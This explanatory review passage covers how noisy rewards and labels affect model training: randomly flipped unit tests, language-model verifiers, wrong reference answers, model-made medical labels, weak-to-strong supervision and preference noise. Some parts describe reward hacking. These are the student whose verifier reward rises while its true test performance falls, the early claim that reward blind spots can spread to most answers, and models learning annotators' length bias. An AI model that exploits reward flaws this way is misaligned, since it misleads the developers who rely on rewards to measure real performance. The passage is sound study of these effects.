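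Feature-dependent label noise moves a classifier's decision boundary in a similar way, but the classifier's training examples stay the same. A model trained on rewards produces its own examples, and training makes the rewarded ones more common. A blind spot in the reward that affects 1% of answers at the start can affect most of them later, so an error rate measured before training doesn't limit how high the rate can go.

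### Four ways to flip test results

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) give the fullest comparison of noise patterns. They trained models on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each, using groups of 16 answers per problem. The reward was the share of tests an answer passed, or −0.25 if the answer had no proper code block. They flipped test results with probability p, drawing new flips each time a problem came up, and then evaluated the trained models on 90 other problems without flipping any results. An answer that passes a share r of the tests has an expected reward of p + (1 − 2p)r, both when each result flips independently and in the three coarser patterns, where several results flip together.

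| Pattern at p = 10% | Qwen3 8B, final reward (runs) | GLM4 9B, final reward (runs) |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | 0.884 (4) | 0.884 (3) |
| All tests for all 16 answers flip together | 0.883 (6) | 0.895 (3) |
| One test flips for all 16 answers | 0.881 (2) | 0.869 (1) |
| All tests for one answer flip together | 0.863 (2) | 0.835 (1) |
| Each result flips separately | 0.852 (2) | 0.864 (1) |

Flips shared by the whole group did less harm than flips applied to each answer separately, although the error rate and the expected reward were the same. When the whole group flips, every advantage changes sign, so the average push is 1 − 2p times the clean one, or 80% of it at p = 10%. Separate flips also mix up the order within a group. If one answer in 16 is correct, the average push under the formula from Rad and colleagues is 54% of the clean one, because false positives among the 15 wrong answers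 inflate σ. If half of the answers are correct, both patterns leave 80%. This explanation fits the results, but most rows come from one or two runs, and Plesner and colleagues say that the size and reliability of the differences remain uncertain.

They studied the whole-group pattern at higher rates with Qwen3 8B. The next table shows the best reward during training, the chance that one attempt passes all three tests, and the chance that at least one of 16 attempts does.

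| Flip rate | Peak reward | One attempt | Any of 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.900 | 0.814 | 0.894 |
| 10% | 0.894 | 0.841 | 0.922 |
| 20% | 0.896 | 0.827 | 0.933 |
| 30% | 0.880 | 0.810 | 0.922 |
| 40% | 0.817 | 0.756 | 0.894 |
| 50% | 0.599 | 0.551 | 0.767 |

Peak scores overstate performance when a run fluctuates, so Plesner and colleagues also averaged two fixed evaluations late in training. The clean run averaged 0.890. Noisy runs were within 1 point of it at every rate up to 20%, 1.4 points below at 25% and 2.0 points below at 30%. From 40% the losses were large. At 50% the flipped test results carry no information, but the model still improved on its untrained score of 0.487 because the penalty for a missing code block never flipped, and the model kept learning the right format from it.

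These results don't establish 20% as a safe level of noise. The 95% confidence interval for the late difference at 20% runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better. The interval accounts for variation between runs but not for the choice of the 90 validation problems, and there was no separate test set. Peak scores on graduate-level science questions were 0.600 with clean rewards, 0.604 with 5% flips and 0.603 with 30% flips, up from 0.540 before training, but each figure comes from a single run.

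Plesner and colleagues also tried 25 combinations of false-positive and false-negative rates, but later showed that this design couldn't determine whether false positives are worse than false negatives. Their code decided once for the whole group of answers whether to introduce false positives, and once whether to introduce false negatives. If only one type of error occurred, every answer with code got the same reward, so swapping the two rates left the learning signal unchanged.

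### A language model as the verifier

Random flips don't produce consistent errors on particular kinds of code, so Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with a language model that predicted whether the code would pass each test. The student's reward on the real tests peaked at 0.900 with clean rewards, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier, and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter verifier. With the smaller verifier, it then fell to 0.652 while the reward from the verifier kept rising.

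Both verifiers accepted more than 90% of correct results, but the smaller one also accepted more wrong ones. Answer-dependent errors would produce this combination of rising reward and falling true performance. Plesner and colleagues interpret the result more cautiously. They ran each verifier once, each verifier judged only its own student's answers, and they compared rewards on training problems with test results on validation problems. The two verifiers led to very different outcomes, but the experiment does not isolate which of their errors was responsible.

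### Wrong reference answers

A verifier can compare answers perfectly and still be wrong if its reference answer is wrong. In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues reported that training on entirely incorrect reference answers brought a mathematics model to within 5% of the accuracy it reached with correct ones. Zhu and Kang (2026) dispute this in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They checked 20 of the supposedly wrong answers by hand and found that 8 were right, mostly because the question had several valid answers or the answer was in a different form. After a fuller check with GPT-5 models and manual samples, they removed 16.4% of the data, leaving 12,769 questions whose answers were actually wrong.

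After training on this set, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on three sets of benchmarks was 8.5 to 10.0% lower than after training on clean answers, and no better than when the reward only checked that the answer was in a box. Training with random integers as reference answers left the model worse than before training.

Unlike a random flip, a wrong reference answer makes the verifier reject every correct answer and accept the wrong answers that match the reference, so J is negative each time that question returns. The wrong references in this experiment were also especially easy to learn, because they were mistakes the same model had made earlier. The model earned 149% more reward on them than on the clean answers.

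This difference in the noise explains part of the apparent conflict with Plesner and colleagues. Their flips are redrawn on every visit, so over time each problem still pushes the model in the right direction. The two studies have similar results at low noise rates, since 10% wrong references reduced the performance of Zhu and Kang's model by about 1.5%. At 50%, the flips are much worse because they leave no information about any problem, while half of Zhu and Kang's questions still have correct references. The studies also used different subjects and models, so the comparison is only rough.

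Zhu and Kang tested five improved training algorithms at 50% noise, and all remained 3.1 to 7.3% below plain GRPO with clean answers. One was a forward correction, proposed by Xin-Qiang Cai and colleagues in 2025, that adjusts the rewards using the noise rates. Even when Zhu and Kang gave it the true rates, it didn't reliably beat plain GRPO. The correction assumes that errors occur independently at fixed rates. With wrong references, the false negative rate is 1 on half of the questions and 0 on the others, so the average rate isn't accurate for any question. El Mansouri and colleagues report gains from the correction, which is compatible with this result because they applied it to actual reward models, whose flip rates they estimated.

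Human errors had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected the 372 (62%) that were wrong. On a test set that had also been corrected, five models trained on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones. With the forward correction, the gap was 5.1 to 16.3%.

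### Model errors against random flips

Developers also use models to label ordinary training data. In medicine, they may use a general vision-language model, which matches images with written descriptions, to label thousands of scans, then train a smaller "student" network on those labels. *From Theory to Decision Rule* (Xu, James and Ryu, 2026) compares labels made this way by BiomedCLIP with correct labels flipped at random at the same rate. Each student also received some expert labels. The table shows the students' AUC with 100 expert labels, averaged over all classes where there are several.

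| Dataset | Labels wrong | Expert labels alone | With BiomedCLIP's labels | With random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCAM, cancer in tissue images | 27.2% | 0.868 | 0.847 | 0.958 |
| ISIC 2019, eight kinds of skin lesion | 20.5% | 0.656 | 0.605 | 0.798 |
| ChestX-ray14, fifteen labels per X-ray | 28.3% | 0.539 | 0.619 | 0.575 |

With other numbers of expert labels, BiomedCLIP's errors remained worse than random flips by 0.09 to 0.11 on PCAM and by 0.08 to 0.20 on ISIC. They were better by 0.03 to 0.04 on the X-rays.

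The gap on PCAM arises because the student learns BiomedCLIP's consistent mistakes, while random flips average out, as is usual with feature-dependent noise. On ISIC, BiomedCLIP classified lesions only as malignant or benign, and the researchers spread each of those labels over eight classes. Much of the ISIC gap probably comes from distinctions that the labels never contained, so it is weaker evidence about the harm of structured errors.

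Random flips are unusually harmful on the X-rays because most findings are rare. If 2% of X-rays show a condition and 28.3% of its labels flip, about 95% of the recorded positives are false. With unlimited data, a model could still rank X-rays by risk, but 5,000 images are far too few. BiomedCLIP scored X-rays only on whether they looked abnormal, which is useful evidence for almost every condition. For the label "No Finding", a higher score is evidence against the label, and the AUC was 0.284.

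Model-made labels can help when expert labels are scarce but can hurt when they are plentiful. On PCAM, adding 50,000 labels from BiomedCLIP to 10 expert labels raised the AUC from 0.579 to 0.846, while adding them to 5,000 expert labels lowered it from 0.970 to 0.874. With many model-made labels and few expert ones, six student networks of very different sizes all had AUCs between 0.841 and 0.865, close to BiomedCLIP's own 0.84. Xu and colleagues therefore suggest adding the model's labels only if a student trained on expert labels alone scores below the labelling model on a small checked set. This rule correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 39 of 42 cases.

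### Weak models that teach stronger ones

A student can also do better than its teacher. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalisation, and study it partly because people may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) treat it as a problem of choosing which labels to keep. They train a small network to predict whether a label is correct from the teacher's internal activations, then train the student only on the highest-scoring labels. The table shows the accuracy of some of their students.

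| Task and teacher (its accuracy) | Student | Before training | Unfiltered weak labels | Filtered weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, OLMo2-1B (43.1%) | OLMo2-13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| General knowledge, Qwen3-0.6B (52.6%) | Qwen3-14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-1.7B (4.3%) | Qwen3-4B | 10.9% | 19.6% | 22.0% | 22.9% |

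Filtered labels work nearly as well as correct labels in all three rows, but correct labels were still significantly better in two of the eight general-knowledge comparisons. The unfiltered mathematics labels helped considerably even though the teacher could hardly solve the test problems. Some of that gain may come from learning the format, which Zhu and Kang found could account for everything their model learned from wrong answers.

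The filter has an advantage over small-loss selection because it learns from examples with known correct answers. Those examples can come from a different benchmark, but the task must have the same form. A filter trained on multiple-choice questions worked on other multiple-choice questions but did worse on chess puzzles. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also note that the filter tends to keep easy questions, as small-loss selection does.

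A teacher's accuracy doesn't reliably indicate how useful its labels are. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove this for students that are linear in the labels and minimise squared error, such as a linear model on fixed features. In the simplest case, the student inherits the part of the teacher's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. Suppose teacher A has an average squared error of 5, of which the student can represent 4, and teacher B has an error of 9, of which it can represent 1. The student does better with B. The same reasoning fits the medical results on PCAM, where the student inherited BiomedCLIP's mistakes but not the random flips.

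Li and Cai also show that unlabelled data can't always reveal which teacher is better. They construct two situations in which each teacher's labels are the same but the true values differ. The best weights for the two teachers are 5/8 and 3/8 in one situation and the reverse in the other. A few clean labels can show which teacher deserves more weight. The number needed depends on how many directions the teachers' labels leave undetermined, not on the size of the student, and there are always fewer such directions than teachers. These theorems don't cover a large network that adjusts all its weights, because its training is not linear in the labels.

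### Noise in human preferences

Where no verifier exists, developers often ask people which of two answers they prefer and train a reward model to predict the choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe. It makes the chance that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the difference d between their rewards:

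P(A preferred) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ).

Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators are equally likely to pick either of two answers with the same reward. They pick the better answer 73% of the time when the rewards differ by 1, and 95% of the time when they differ by 3. Annotators will therefore disagree most often on close pairs. This looks like feature-dependent noise, but it causes no bias if annotators do choose this way. The frequency of each choice is then the class probability that the reward model is meant to learn, and the logistic loss recovers the reward differences from it.

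Accidental clicks are label noise in the strict sense. If 10% of choices flip at random, a true reward difference of 3 looks like 1.8, because the better answer now wins only 86% of the time. The preferred answer stays the same in every pair, but the differences no longer add up. If A is 3 above B and B is 3 above C, the recorded choices put A 1.8 above B and B 1.8 above C, but A only 2.2 above C instead of 3.6. A Bradley–Terry reward model therefore can't fit all of the recorded frequencies, even with unlimited data.

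A bias that annotators share is harder to detect. Suppose they all add half a point to an answer's reward for every extra paragraph. Their choices then follow a Bradley–Terry model exactly, with the length bonus included in the reward. No one can distinguish the bias from a real preference using the choices alone, and a language model trained on that reward learns to write longer answers.

Graded labels give some information about which choices are doubtful, since annotators may say that an answer is "significantly better" or only "negligibly better". One of several improvised methods for using these grades treats the four usual ones as 95%, 85%, 75% and 65% chances that the preferred answer is really better, in effect guessing a flip rate for each grade. Afsharrad and colleagues instead learn the boundaries between grades, on the scale of reward differences, from the data. Their reward models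 predicted the grade of new pairs to within one level about 85% of the time. The learned boundaries describe how annotators use the grades, so they would also reflect any bias that the annotators share.
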